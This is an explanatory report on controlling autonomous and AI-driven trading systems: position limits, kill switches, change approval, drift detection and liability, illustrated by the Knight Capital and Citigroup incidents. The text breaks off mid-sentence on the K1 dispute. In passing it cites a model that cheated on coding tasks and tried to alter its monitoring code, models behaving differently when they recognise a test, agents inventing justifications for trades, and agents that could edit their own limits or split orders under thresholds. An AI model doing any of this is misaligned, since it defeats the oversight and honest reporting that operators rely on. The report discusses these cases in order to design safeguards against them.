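In August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost control of its order router, a program that split orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The router followed fixed rules and learned nothing, so the case is a baseline for what ordinary software can do without effective limits. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure through several steps:

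1. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. It did not test the old code again.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's activation flag. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, orders with that flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept trading for orders that were already complete.

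In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost over $460 million, part of which may have come from closing the positions later.

A limit on order size would not have helped Knight, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Knight could have compared the number of shares leaving the router with the number customers had ordered, but it had no such check. It did limit order prices to within 9.5% of the market price, but that limit did not cover these orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

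Knight had already set the most useful limit, a $2 million position limit on the account that collected the unmatched trades, but no software enforced it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions. With the limit enforced, the same percentage loss would have been around $140,000, plus any losses from orders already sent.

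Knight's staff could not make up for the missing controls. An internal system sent 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The main monitoring screen showed positions without their limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

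Knight agreed to pay $12 million, the SEC (2013) announced, in the first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5.

### Citigroup and the 2022 flash crash

Citigroup had far more controls than Knight, but on 2 May 2022 it set off a sudden fall in European shares, often called the Nordic flash crash. A trader in its London business wanted to sell $58 million of shares. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order was for $444 billion.

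The trader checked the total, but a price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the screen showed the −58,000,000 the trader expected. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click.

The remaining controls stopped most of the order, but not all of it (values are rounded):

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
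|---|---|---|
| Original basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader chose a VWAP algorithm, which spread the sales over the day. That is a large part of why Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later. An index of European shares outside the UK had by then fallen to just over 4% below its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

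A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but its London desk had not introduced it. Another control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the change until after the crash.

Monitoring also failed. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and its replacement did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that a second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

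Afterwards, Citigroup set a limit of $4 billion on baskets in London and lowered the hard limit for each share in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. The basket limit would stop a repeat of the $444 billion order but allow a $3 billion one, about 50 times what the trader intended.

### When there is no intended order to compare with

At both firms, a person had asked for a specific trade and the software received or produced something else. A control can detect such errors by comparing the two. A system that develops its own strategies has no instruction for a specific trade to compare with. If it buys $2 million of a share, that may be what its strategy requires, so the limits have to define what is acceptable without relying on an instruction.

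In its review of AI in trading, FMSB argues that existing controls can still do this. They sit outside the AI model and check its output before it reaches the market, which caps the exposure the model can take on. The argument amounts to a simple calculation:

largest loss = position limit × largest fall in price

If a position is limited to $1 million, a 20% fall in its value loses at most $200,000, whether a fixed rule, a neural network or a language model chose it. The operator can calculate this without understanding the strategy.

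The calculation holds only if the limit covers every account and venue the system can use and the operator anticipates how far the price could fall. A bet on falling prices can lose more than the position's original value, because a share's price can more than double. The calculation also limits only a single loss, not the total of many.

FMSB acknowledges some of these gaps. Where such controls do not adequately limit a model's behaviour, it suggests adding others that detect unexpected results. It says no one in wholesale markets currently uses AI to run the controls, and warns that doing so would change the protection they provide. It also considers it an open question whether a firm's controls would still meet the US rule's "reasonably designed" standard for highly autonomous market-making agents.

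### Losses that pass every check

The simplest way to lose a lot of money without reaching a daily limit is to lose it slowly. If the system with $5 million loses $10,000 every day, it never reaches its daily loss limit of $50,000, but after 250 trading days it has lost half its capital. A separate limit on the total fall from the account's peak would stop this. If the operator sets it at 10%, trading stops after 50 days, with $500,000 lost. A tighter limit would stop trading sooner, but it would also stop more good strategies after ordinary bad luck.

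Position limits can fail when several positions are really one bet. Suppose the system may hold $500,000 of any one share, and it buys that much of ten chip makers. Each position has a daily standard deviation of 2%, or $10,000. For n equal positions whose returns have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio is

$10,000 × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If the ten chip makers' shares moved independently, their combined risk would be about $31,600. With a correlation of 0.8, it is about $90,600, nearly three times as much. Every position is within its limit, but a 10% fall in all ten shares would cost the account $500,000.

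Rule 15c3-5 mentions thresholds by sector as an option, and one for chip makers would help here, but not if the system bought a bank, a house builder and a bond fund that all depended on the same change in interest rates. A broader check is a stress test, in which the software calculates, before accepting an order, what the whole portfolio would then lose in scenarios such as a jump in interest rates. The test covers only scenarios that someone has thought of, and a system that searches for profitable trades may find a risk that none of them includes.

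A limit on net exposure (bets on rising prices minus bets on falling ones) can miss large positions that offset each other. Knight's bets in both directions totaled $6.65 billion, but its net exposure was only $0.35 billion. An operator therefore also needs a limit on the total.

A pattern of orders can mislead other traders even if each order is acceptable. A spoofer's false buy order can have a normal price and size, and cancelling it reduces the firm's exposure, so pre-trade checks would not normally reject either step. RTS 6 relies on separate surveillance for market abuse, which has to produce alerts by the following day. An alert may lead to an investigation, but by then the system could have repeated the pattern thousands of times. FMSB recommends independent controls that check for prohibited patterns.

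A system can also learn to hold the largest position its limit allows. Suppose an operator expects positions of about $500,000 and sets a limit of $2 million for emergencies. A system trained without a penalty for risk will tend to hold the full $2 million in normal trading, so each price move will earn or lose four times as much as the operator expected.

ESMA wants firms to count how often their controls trigger, but a system that stays just below a hard block never triggers it. A soft block at 80% of the limit would reveal that the system was trading close to the limit if the warning went to a person. If the warning went to the system and needed only a confirmation, the system could override it as easily as Citigroup's trader did. The operator should also record how much of each limit the system uses, and set the limit at a position the operator would accept the system holding every day.

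A limit can create a new risk by blocking only part of a trade. Suppose a strategy buys shares in one oil company and bets against another, so that changes in the oil price hardly affect the combined position. If the software accepts the purchase but rejects the other order, the strategy is left exposed to the oil price. Something similar happened to Citigroup's basket, where the hard blocks removed 58 shares and let the rest proceed. When orders belong together, the software needs to accept or reject all of them.

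### In the prompt, in the reward or on the order path

An operator who wants a system to hold no more than $100,000 of any share can put this limit in three places:

| Location | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Tells a language model what to do | The model ignores or misreads it |
| Reward function | Makes exceeding the limit less rewarding during training | The expected gain is larger than the penalty |
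| Order path | Rejects the order | The limit is too high, misses some positions or is not connected |

Suppose a language model follows the rule in its prompt in 99.9% of decisions and makes 100 decisions a day. If its errors are independent, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, on any one day and about 88% over a month of 21 trading days. Real agents can be much less reliable, as DXAP's agents were when told to state their liquidation distance.

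A penalty in the reward function for breaking a risk limit has the same weakness as a penalty for spoofing, since training favours breaking the limit whenever the expected gain exceeds the penalty. A check on the order path rejects any order that would break the limit, regardless of its expected profit.

The order path is the right place for any limit that the operator can express in numbers. But a check there uses only orders and positions, so it can't distinguish a purchase based on public news from one based on an insider tip. Rules about the reasons for a trade still depend on the agent's prompt, its training and later surveillance.

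Checks in the order path also offer less protection if the trading system can change their settings. An agent that writes its own code might have access to the server where the operator stores the limits. A limit that the agent can edit is hardly stronger than an instruction in its prompt, so the checks should run under an account the agent cannot use. The ban on traders overriding hard blocks should apply to agents too. After a rejection, an agent may try again with smaller orders, so the software has to count their combined size.

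A backtest needs to include the same limits. If a strategy holds $300,000 of a share in the simulation but may hold only $100,000 in the market, its test results come from a position it would not be allowed to take in live trading.

### Closing positions after the orders stop

A kill switch stops a system from adding to its positions but does not close the ones it already has. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel unfilled orders. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that one decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them, although the firm does not need a single button for every system. It also mentions gradual procedures to avoid disrupting the market. None of this covers existing positions, and when Knight's router stopped, the firm still had $6.65 billion of them to deal with.

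Cancelling every order can increase the risk. A kill switch that does so also removes any stop-loss orders the system has placed at the exchange and any unfilled orders that would have hedged existing positions. A firm that can cancel "any subset" of its orders, in ESMA's words, can leave these protective orders in place if it can identify them.

Selling everything at once is not always the answer. Suppose a stopped system holds 200,000 shares worth $10 million, and a million shares change hands each day. An immediate sale might push the price down enough to cost 3%, or $300,000. Selling at 10% of daily volume takes two days and might cost only 0.5%, or $50,000, but the price can move in the meantime. For a sale at a steady pace, the standard deviation of the result is

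position × daily standard deviation × √(days ÷ 3)

With a daily standard deviation of 2%, this is $10 million × 0.02 × √(2 ÷ 3), or about $163,000. The slower sale is cheaper on average, but it could cost more if the price falls far enough over the two days. If many firms are selling the same share, both options cost more.

Someone has to make this choice while the system is off, and needs a reliable list of the system's positions. Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from, because the account mixed trades from several sources. The firm also needs a way to trade without the faulty system, such as a simple execution algorithm under a trader's control. Its software should have an exit-only mode, which accepts orders that shrink a position and rejects orders that enlarge or reverse it. Otherwise the limits that stopped the system could also block the trades that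 would reduce its risk.

The order of the sales also matters, because closing a hedge first leaves the position it protected exposed. An operator trading with borrowed money may have less time to sell, because a lender or exchange can demand more margin or close the positions itself. An operator can prepare by calculating how long each permitted position would take to sell and lowering the limit on any that would take too long.

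## Approving changes and noticing when a strategy stops working

A firm needs its kill switch less often if it tests every change before using it in the market. This is simple with a fixed algorithm, because the firm can test a version once and use it until someone edits the code. But a system that retrains after each trading day changes slightly every time. During a two-week test it changes ten times, so the version the firm approves is already out of date.

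### What counts as a change

The European Commission's RTS 6 requires someone chosen by senior management to authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. ESMA's 2026 briefing equates a substantial update with a material change, which means anything that could affect how an algorithm, system or strategy behaves, how much risk it takes or whether it complies with the rules. The briefing's examples include new decision rules, additional assets, different risk limits, a new data supplier, and retraining a machine-learning component.

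The briefing is less clear about when firms must retest. It says they must test after every material change, but for the changes on its list it says only that considering a retest is good practice. The difference hardly matters for retraining, because retraining is meant to change the system's behaviour.

ESMA also defines a strategy as a set of decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective". A strategy must result in observable trading behaviour, and firms must be able to test it and tell it apart from others. A firm with a research loop could call everything the loop produces one strategy, or call each of 10,000 formulas a separate one. ESMA warns against both extremes, because supervisors have to be able to link abusive or disorderly trading to a particular strategy. A newly written formula needs testing before it trades, whether it counts as a new strategy or a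 material change to an old one.

If a system learns from every trade, the definition of a material change, taken literally, would require the firm to stop it for tests after each one. The firm can avoid this by running two copies. One keeps learning but doesn't trade. The firm trades with the other, which stays fixed until the firm replaces it each month with a tested snapshot of the learning copy. The trading copy is then always somewhat out of date, which matters little for a strategy that holds shares for weeks but could ruin one that predicts prices one second ahead.

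FMSB describes a more permissive arrangement, in which a currency dealer's models update themselves on live data. It says these models should go through the same validation as any other model that updates in real time, with real-time controls in proportion to the risk. In effect, the dealer approves the method of updating instead of each updated model.

ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change nobody has tested. Suppose a firm replays the same 1,000 past market situations through each new version, and orders a full retest if the average position differs by more than 5% from the previous version's. If weekly retraining raises the average position by 2% each time, no single change triggers a retest, but after a year the average position is 1.02⁵² ≈ 2.8 times as large. Comparing each version with the last one that passed a full test would trigger a retest in the third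 week.

### From a frozen version to full size

A staged release limits how much money is at risk while the operator is still learning how a version behaves. It might look like this:

| Stage | What the operator finds out | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | What exactly is under test | Code, model parameters, prompt, training data, objective |
| Independent validation | Whether someone else gets the same results | Tests, number of trials, retraining history, validator |
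| Run without money | Whether the live software matches the backtest | Orders it would have sent, and any mismatches |
| Small capital | What trading really costs | Limits, trades, costs, every human intervention |
| Wider limits | How costs grow with size | Old and new limits, reason, approver |
| Rollback, if needed | Whether the previous version still works | Trigger, time, open positions, version restored |

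The records cover the four items the AFM considers a minimum for self-learning algorithms: model versions, retraining history, changes to the objective, and a log of interventions. RTS 6 also requires firms to record what each material change was, when it happened, who made it and who approved it. When a system rewrites itself, no person makes the change, so firms should record which version of the system did.

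A trading agent's behaviour depends on its code, its memory, which grows with every trade, and a language model that the provider may update, so saving the code alone doesn't freeze the agent. The AFM warns that firms may be unable to reconstruct decisions if suppliers don't offer enough logging or version control.

During validation, RTS 6 requires the firm to make sure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". This standard is hard to apply to a system that was given only a goal, because nobody has written down the intended behaviour. The operator therefore has to describe it before testing begins. For example, the operator might expect the system to make 20 to 60 trades a day, hold each share for at least two days and never borrow. The operator can later detect drift by comparing the system's trading with this description.

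FMSB's minimum requirement for validation is that outputs are reproducible under equivalent conditions. A finished program can meet this, but an agent that decides each trade from a prompt often can't, as the bitcoin experiment showed. A validator could run such an agent many times and check whether the worst run is acceptable.

Running the system for a month without money tests the software, but a month is far too short to test profitability, because the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio measured over one month is about 3.5. It is more useful to run the backtest over the same month afterwards and compare the orders. If the system produced 800 orders and the backtest reproduces only 760 of them, the other 40 may be a sign of late data or leakage. The AFM notes that language models sometimes comply because they recognise a test, so this stage should look exactly like live trading to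 the system.

When real trading starts, RTS 6 calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring, even if the algorithm has already worked on another exchange. Small trades are a quick way to check the backtest's cost estimate. Suppose the backtest assumed a gain of 0.12% per trade before costs, and costs of 0.10%. If actual costs vary from trade to trade with a standard deviation of 0.20%, 400 trades are enough to estimate the average cost to within about 0.01% (0.20% ÷ √400). If that average turns out to be 0.15%, the strategy loses money even if its predictions are as good as the backtest suggested.

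Larger orders move prices more, so the operator has to measure costs again at each step, for example at $50,000, $250,000 and $1 million. ESMA's list includes changes to risk thresholds, so each increase needs its own approval.

Rollback can also fail. When Knight Capital's staff removed the new code from seven working servers, they activated the old fault on all of them. In a system that develops its own strategies, the previous version may also inherit positions it would never have opened, and might sell them all at once. RTS 6 requires firms to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions after a disruption. An operator can rehearse a rollback while the account is still small.

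These records are reliable only if whoever makes a change cannot also edit the log. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) describes the indictment of a former employee of the quantitative investment firm Two Sigma. He allegedly tampered with the parameters of its models and, when the firm found out, made further unauthorised changes to hide it. Software might do something similar. The AFM cites an experiment by Anthropic in which a language model learned to cheat on programming tasks and tried to modify the code that monitored it. The firm should therefore keep the log where neither the system nor its developers can alter it, and check daily that the running code and parameters match the approved version.

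### Changes in inputs and behaviour

A version that passed every test can still drift. The AFM points out that a self-learning algorithm may act differently because of new data, different market conditions or the market's response to its trades, even if its code stays the same. An operator can look for drift in the system's inputs, trading behaviour and results.

A common measure for inputs is the population stability index. It sorts past and recent data into categories and adds up, over all categories,

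(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose 50% of the days in the training data were calm, 40% were normal and 10% were turbulent. In the past three months, the shares were 20%, 40% and 40%. The population stability index is then −0.3 × ln 0.4 + 0 + 0.3 × ln 4 = 0.69. Users conventionally treat values above 0.25 as a large shift. The strategy may still do well, but its test results come mostly from days unlike the current ones.

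Changes in trading behaviour also show up quickly. Suppose the approved version averaged 40 trades a day, with a daily standard deviation of 8, and the average over the last ten days was 50. If the days are independent, the standard error of the ten-day average is 8 ÷ √10 ≈ 2.5 trades, so the increase is about four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. The operator can run the same test on leverage, holding periods, cancelled orders and how much of each limit the system uses.

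RTS 6 requires real-time alerts within five seconds of unanticipated trading. These are meant for sudden faults, and a system whose positions grow by 2% a week might never set one off. Detecting such gradual drift requires comparisons over days or weeks.

An alert about behaviour is a reason to investigate but does not prove that anything is wrong, since a more volatile market may call for more trades. If other investors discover the same signal, a strategy can also stop earning money while its inputs and behaviour look normal, and the problem will be visible only in its results.

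### How long results take

The rule for the length of a backtest also applies to live results. To tell a real decline in the Sharpe ratio from bad luck at two standard errors, an operator needs about

years = (2 ÷ decline in the Sharpe ratio)²

| Sharpe ratio before | Sharpe ratio after | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2 months |
| 2 | 0 | 1 year |
| 1 | 0 | 4 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 16 years |

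A high-frequency firm can therefore rely on its results to detect a failure, but an operator with an ordinary stock-picking strategy cannot. These times are also optimistic, because the chance of detecting the failure by then is only 50%, and because they count from the day the strategy failed, which the operator doesn't know. If a strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1 for four years before it failed, its average since launch would take another six and a half years to fall two standard errors below its expected level.

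*Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) illustrates the role of luck with forty simulated accounts that all have a true Sharpe ratio of 1. Their values remain widely spread over the full three years. At 10% volatility, such accounts gain 30% on average in that time, but about one in 24 loses money.

Long losing periods are also normal. A drawdown is the period an account spends below its previous peak, and *Two centuries of trend following* (2014) puts its typical length at 1 ÷ (Sharpe ratio)² years. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.7, a typical drawdown lasts about two years, and one of four years would not be exceptional.

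### Stopping a strategy that still works

Few operators will wait four years, so many set a loss limit instead. The risk is that the limit stops a sound strategy after ordinary bad luck. If returns are normally distributed and independent, and the position stays the same size, the chance that a strategy at some time falls d below its starting capital is

exp(−2μd/σ²)

where μ is the expected annual return and σ the annual volatility. With a return of 10%, a volatility of 10% and a limit of 10%, this is exp(−2), or about 13.5%. More than one in eight sound strategies would hit the limit eventually. The next table compares this strategy with a worthless one that has the same volatility and an expected return of zero:

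| Loss limit | Sound strategy hits it at some time | Sound strategy hits it within four years | Worthless strategy hits it within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 37% | 80% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 13% | 62% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 32% |

A limit of 10% separates a sound strategy from a worthless one fairly well, but 38% of worthless strategies don't reach it within four years. Leverage makes the limit less informative. If the operator doubles the position, the return and volatility both double, and the sound strategy's chance of ever hitting the 10% limit rises from 13.5% to 37%.

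Limits measured from the account's highest value are stricter, because every strategy eventually hits them. Under the same assumptions, the sound strategy first falls 10% from a peak after 2.2 years on average, and the worthless one after one year. With a 20% limit, the averages are 25 years and four years. An operator who wants to keep good strategies running should choose the wider limit and, if a 20% loss is too large, trade a smaller position.

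One response to a loss is to lower the estimate of a strategy's Sharpe ratio without stopping the strategy. *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?* (2017) calculates how far the estimate should fall, given the length and depth of the drawdown. It also points out that managers and investors tend to underestimate the drawdowns that a given Sharpe ratio implies.

As a simpler example, suppose an operator thinks a new strategy is equally likely to have a true Sharpe ratio of 1 or 0, and it loses 10% in its first year with a volatility of 10%. That loss is 0.22 times as likely if the ratio is 1 as it is if the ratio is 0, so the probability that the ratio is 1 falls from 50% to 18%. An operator who started at 90% would still be at 67%, but the lower starting point is usually more realistic for the winner of a large automated search. The operator can cut the position as the probability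 falls, without waiting for proof that the strategy doesn't work.

### Explaining decisions or monitoring outputs

Because results arrive slowly, it would help to know why a system trades as it does. FMSB expects explanations of complex models to reach practical limits, so it prefers monitoring outputs. ESMA says that trading algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms are responsible for explaining how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It derives this from RTS 6, which requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. The AFM adds that problematic behaviour is harder to detect or stop without explanations.

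FMSB's members have an interest in the answer because they would have to produce these explanations, but the argument is good. For example, DX Terminal Pro's agents sometimes justified trades with rules nobody had given them. Those explanations would have misled a reviewer who relied on them, while the record of orders was correct.

Monitoring outputs works less well when losses are rare. Suppose a strategy sells insurance against market crashes. It earns 0.5% in a normal month and loses 40% in a crash, which happens on average once in 60 months. It loses about 2% a year in the long run, but it has a two-thirds chance of getting through its first two years without a crash, and its outputs would then look excellent. A reviewer who understands what the strategy does can ask about the 40% loss before the first trade.

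FMSB describes a case in which outputs alone are not enough. A firm that uses AI to help set prices for its clients may struggle to show a client that a price is fair if the firm can't tell why the price changed.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. Compliance staff can understand a strategy in general terms, without tracing every trade to its inputs, by reading its code or, less completely, by testing how a neural network reacts to invented situations. If a system allows neither, the operator can still limit the system's capital to an amount the operator can afford to lose.

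### More proposals than people can review

Systems can write strategies much faster than people can check them. Suppose a research loop proposes 10,000 strategies a year, and a firm has three reviewers who each spend 1,400 hours a year checking them. The reviewers have 25 minutes per proposal. If a careful review takes 14 hours, they can do 300 a year.

An automatic test can reduce the number of proposals people have to review, but the quality of the approved strategies still depends on how thorough the reviewers are. If 20 of 1,000 proposals are sound, and the test passes half of the sound ones and 5% of the others, 10 sound strategies and 49 bad ones remain. Reviewers with enough time might reject 80% of the bad strategies and one of the sound ones, so about half of the approved strategies would be sound. If they are rushed and reject only 30% of the bad ones, the share drops to about a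 fifth.

Monitoring takes the same people's time. If a firm tracks 50 measures for each of 40 systems, and each measure has a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, staff receive about 20 false alarms a day. Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings with one click, and adding a person to the process provides little protection when warnings are that easy to dismiss.

A second language model could do some of the reviewing, but it may miss the same mistakes as the first, especially if both come from the same developer. It is better suited to finding reasons to reject a proposal than to giving final approval.

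RTS 6 lets firms match the depth of a review to the size of the change. Firms could approve routine retraining automatically if the new version stays close to the last fully tested one, which would leave reviewers more time for new objectives, new markets and higher limits. New strategies still need a full review, so the firm has to limit how many the system may submit. If the system proposes 10,000 strategies a year and the firm can review 300, it must discard the other 9,700 by rules fixed in advance. The Deflated Sharpe ratio of each remaining strategy should still account for all 10,000 trials.

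## Who answers for a strategy no person wrote

A strategy can pass every review and still lose a client's money. The client knows whose judgement to question if a portfolio manager picked the trades, but when software developed the strategy, several companies may have had a part in it, and each can blame another.

### From the developer to the client

Suppose a pension fund entrusts $50 million to an investment manager. The manager uses a trading agent that a software developer built on another company's language model. A broker passes the agent's orders to the exchange. The agent borrows heavily, and the fund loses $4 million.

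The fund can't sue the agent, because English law does not treat software as a legal person. In July 2026, a panel of legal experts set out how English law deals with unintended losses of this kind, in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement does not bind courts, but the law firm Enyo Law, in *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), expects it to be influential. Applied to the example, its principles give roughly this picture:

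| Party | What it contributed | Main obstacle to a claim by the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A general-purpose language model | No contract with the fund, and little knowledge of how others use the model |
| Developer | The trading agent | Usually no contract with the fund |
| Manager | The choice of agent, its goal and limits, and supervision | A loss alone does not prove a lack of care |
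| Broker | Access to the exchange | It did not choose the trades |

The manager is the obvious party to sue, because it has a contract with the fund and a professional duty of care. Enyo Law explains that a professional may be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model, failing to test it or failing to check its outputs. A claim against the other companies is harder, because English law rarely awards compensation for purely financial losses to a claimant who has no contract with the careless party, unless that party took responsibility towards the claimant.

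The manager can then try to recover the money from the developer, but their contract may limit the amount. If the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's licence fee of $300,000 and the manager owes the fund the full $4 million, the manager bears $3.7 million itself.

Where no contract settles who is responsible, a system's autonomy shifts responsibility towards its developer. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input. This could give developers a reason to make customers click "approve" before each trade, even if the customers cannot judge the trade.

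Financial regulators are more concerned with who must ensure that trading follows the rules than with who compensates the fund. These can be different companies. If the agent is faulty, the developer might owe the manager compensation, while the manager alone answers to the regulator for the fault.

### Bought algorithms and direct access in the EU

ESMA says that an investment firm remains "fully and solely responsible" for following EU trading rules when it uses a bought or outsourced algorithm. The firm has to understand and control how the algorithm works, and its contract with the supplier should give it access to test documents and records. The firm must also be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

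These conditions are hard to meet for an agent built on someone else's language model. The manager in the example has no contract with the model provider, which may keep its test results private and replace the model at any time. A new model could be a material change that requires new tests, so the manager needs at least a fixed model version and advance notice of updates. ESMA accepts that a firm may not directly control a third party's system and lets it cover technical requirements by contract, but the firm remains responsible.

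When one firm's algorithm generates orders and another firm executes them, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading too, so it can't defend itself by saying the orders came from elsewhere. If the algorithm's supplier is outside the EU and has no licence there, the EU firm alone is responsible.

A broker that offers direct electronic access, which lets a client send orders to an exchange through the broker's membership, must also ensure that the client follows the trading rules. The broker alone is responsible unless the client is a licensed investment firm, in which case each is responsible for its own duties. The broker is not liable under this rule for losses from lawful trades, even if a client's agent loses $10 million.

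The EU's AI Act adds little for most trading systems. Its strictest requirements, such as an assessment before a product goes on sale, apply to uses it classes as high-risk, and ESMA wrote in February 2026 that algorithmic trading was not among them. A system that deals directly with people may still have to disclose that it is an AI. An agent that chats with a client could therefore have a disclosure duty that an agent trading $50 million without client contact does not have. ESMA's briefing predates the July 2026 amendments to the Act, and the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually, so firms need to check their position again. The trading rules apply whether or not a system is classed as high-risk.

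### Model risk management for banks

US bank supervisors issue guidance on model risk, the risk of losing money because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. On 17 April 2026, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other agencies, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

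It recommends that banks begin with a clear statement of what a model is for, validate it before use, compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep an inventory of all models. It also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get a model changed. These principles also apply to models that banks buy, even if the seller keeps the code secret.

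A footnote leaves generative and agentic AI out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but keeps other kinds of AI in. It does not define agentic AI. For the four ways of producing a strategy, a reasonable reading is:

| What the bank uses | Does SR 26-2 cover it? |
|---|---|
| A formula found by a search program | Yes |
| A policy trained by reinforcement learning | Probably, unless supervisors consider it agentic |
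| A formula written by a language model | Probably the formula, but not the language model |
| An agent that decides each trade from a prompt | No |

The guidance therefore leaves out the system whose next trade is hardest to predict. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that bankers have to sort out agentic AI themselves. Another American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, interprets the exclusion as a response to the speed of change, not as permission to do without governance.

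The text supports the second reading. Under the same footnote, a bank should use its own risk management to determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. Supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices and violations of the law. The exclusion removes less than it seems to, because SR 26-2 is not binding even for the models it covers, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it.

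Supervisors have no agreed standard for judging whether a bank has validated an agent well. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request would gather views but would not create any duties.

The UK's equivalent, the Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, has no such exclusion. It has been in force since May 2024 and applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. Its definition of a model includes those with non-numerical outputs, so it can cover a language model. A bank must also make a named senior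 manager responsible for the whole framework, so the supervisor has someone to question even if no person wrote the strategy.

### Brokers and advisers in the US

US securities regulators apply existing duties to firms that use automated systems. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A broker that uses an AI agent must therefore supervise it. The SEC's staff said in 2017 that automated investment advisers owe clients the same fiduciary duty as human advisers. In 2023, the SEC proposed special rules on conflicts of interest in the use of predictive technology, but it withdrew them in June 2025.

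FINRA requires the employee primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a broker's algorithmic strategy for trading shares to register as a securities trader, which involves passing an exam. The rule also covers the person who supervises this work from day to day. It fits awkwardly when a research loop writes the strategy, because the closest match to the designer is probably whoever set up the loop and decides which results to trade. A broker can comply by naming that person and the supervisor, but they may know much less about the strategy than an author would.

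### Boundaries for agents

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, has made more specific proposals. Agents are already common in finance, though mostly for other tasks. In a survey cited by TechCentral (2026), 52% of respondents from the sector said they were using or piloting agents, for work such as fraud detection and customer service.

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) put forward 12 practices for consultation. Those for agents include:

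- a list of actions that an agent may not take, or may take only with human approval
- approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value
- limits on the data, software and other agents that an agent can interact with
- an identifier for each agent, and a log of its reasoning, the tools it used and the result
- checks on whether people approve nearly everything an agent suggests

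An approval threshold suits payments better than trading, because a trading agent can split a purchase into orders that each fall below it. The firm can prevent this by applying the threshold to the total position. Requiring approval for every order can take too much time. Qwen made 1,418 trades in the two-week Alpha Arena contest, or about 142 per trading day. At two minutes each, approving them would take nearly five hours a day. When an agent trades this often, people can realistically approve only exceptions, such as a new asset, the first use of borrowed money or a position above a set size.

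The FSB also suggests that a system's designers should not be the ones who monitor it. Where software does most of the monitoring, institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability". This assigns responsibility but does not help the responsible person notice a problem in time.

Firms can choose which of the practices to adopt, as they are not an international standard. But the law firm Linklaters, in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* (2026), expects that supervisors may start using them to judge whether firms meet their existing duties. A firm that let an agent trade without limits on its actions would then find it harder to claim that it had been careful. The consultation closed on 22 July, and the final report was expected in October 2026, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

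### The dispute over K1

A real chain of this kind reached the English High Court in Tyndaris v VWM. The Austrian company 42.cx had developed K1, a system that read news and social media to predict how US share prices would move. The investment manager Tyndaris used K1 to run an account for VWM, the company of the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan. Of the $2.5 billion total, Li put in $250 million and borrowed the rest from Citigroup.

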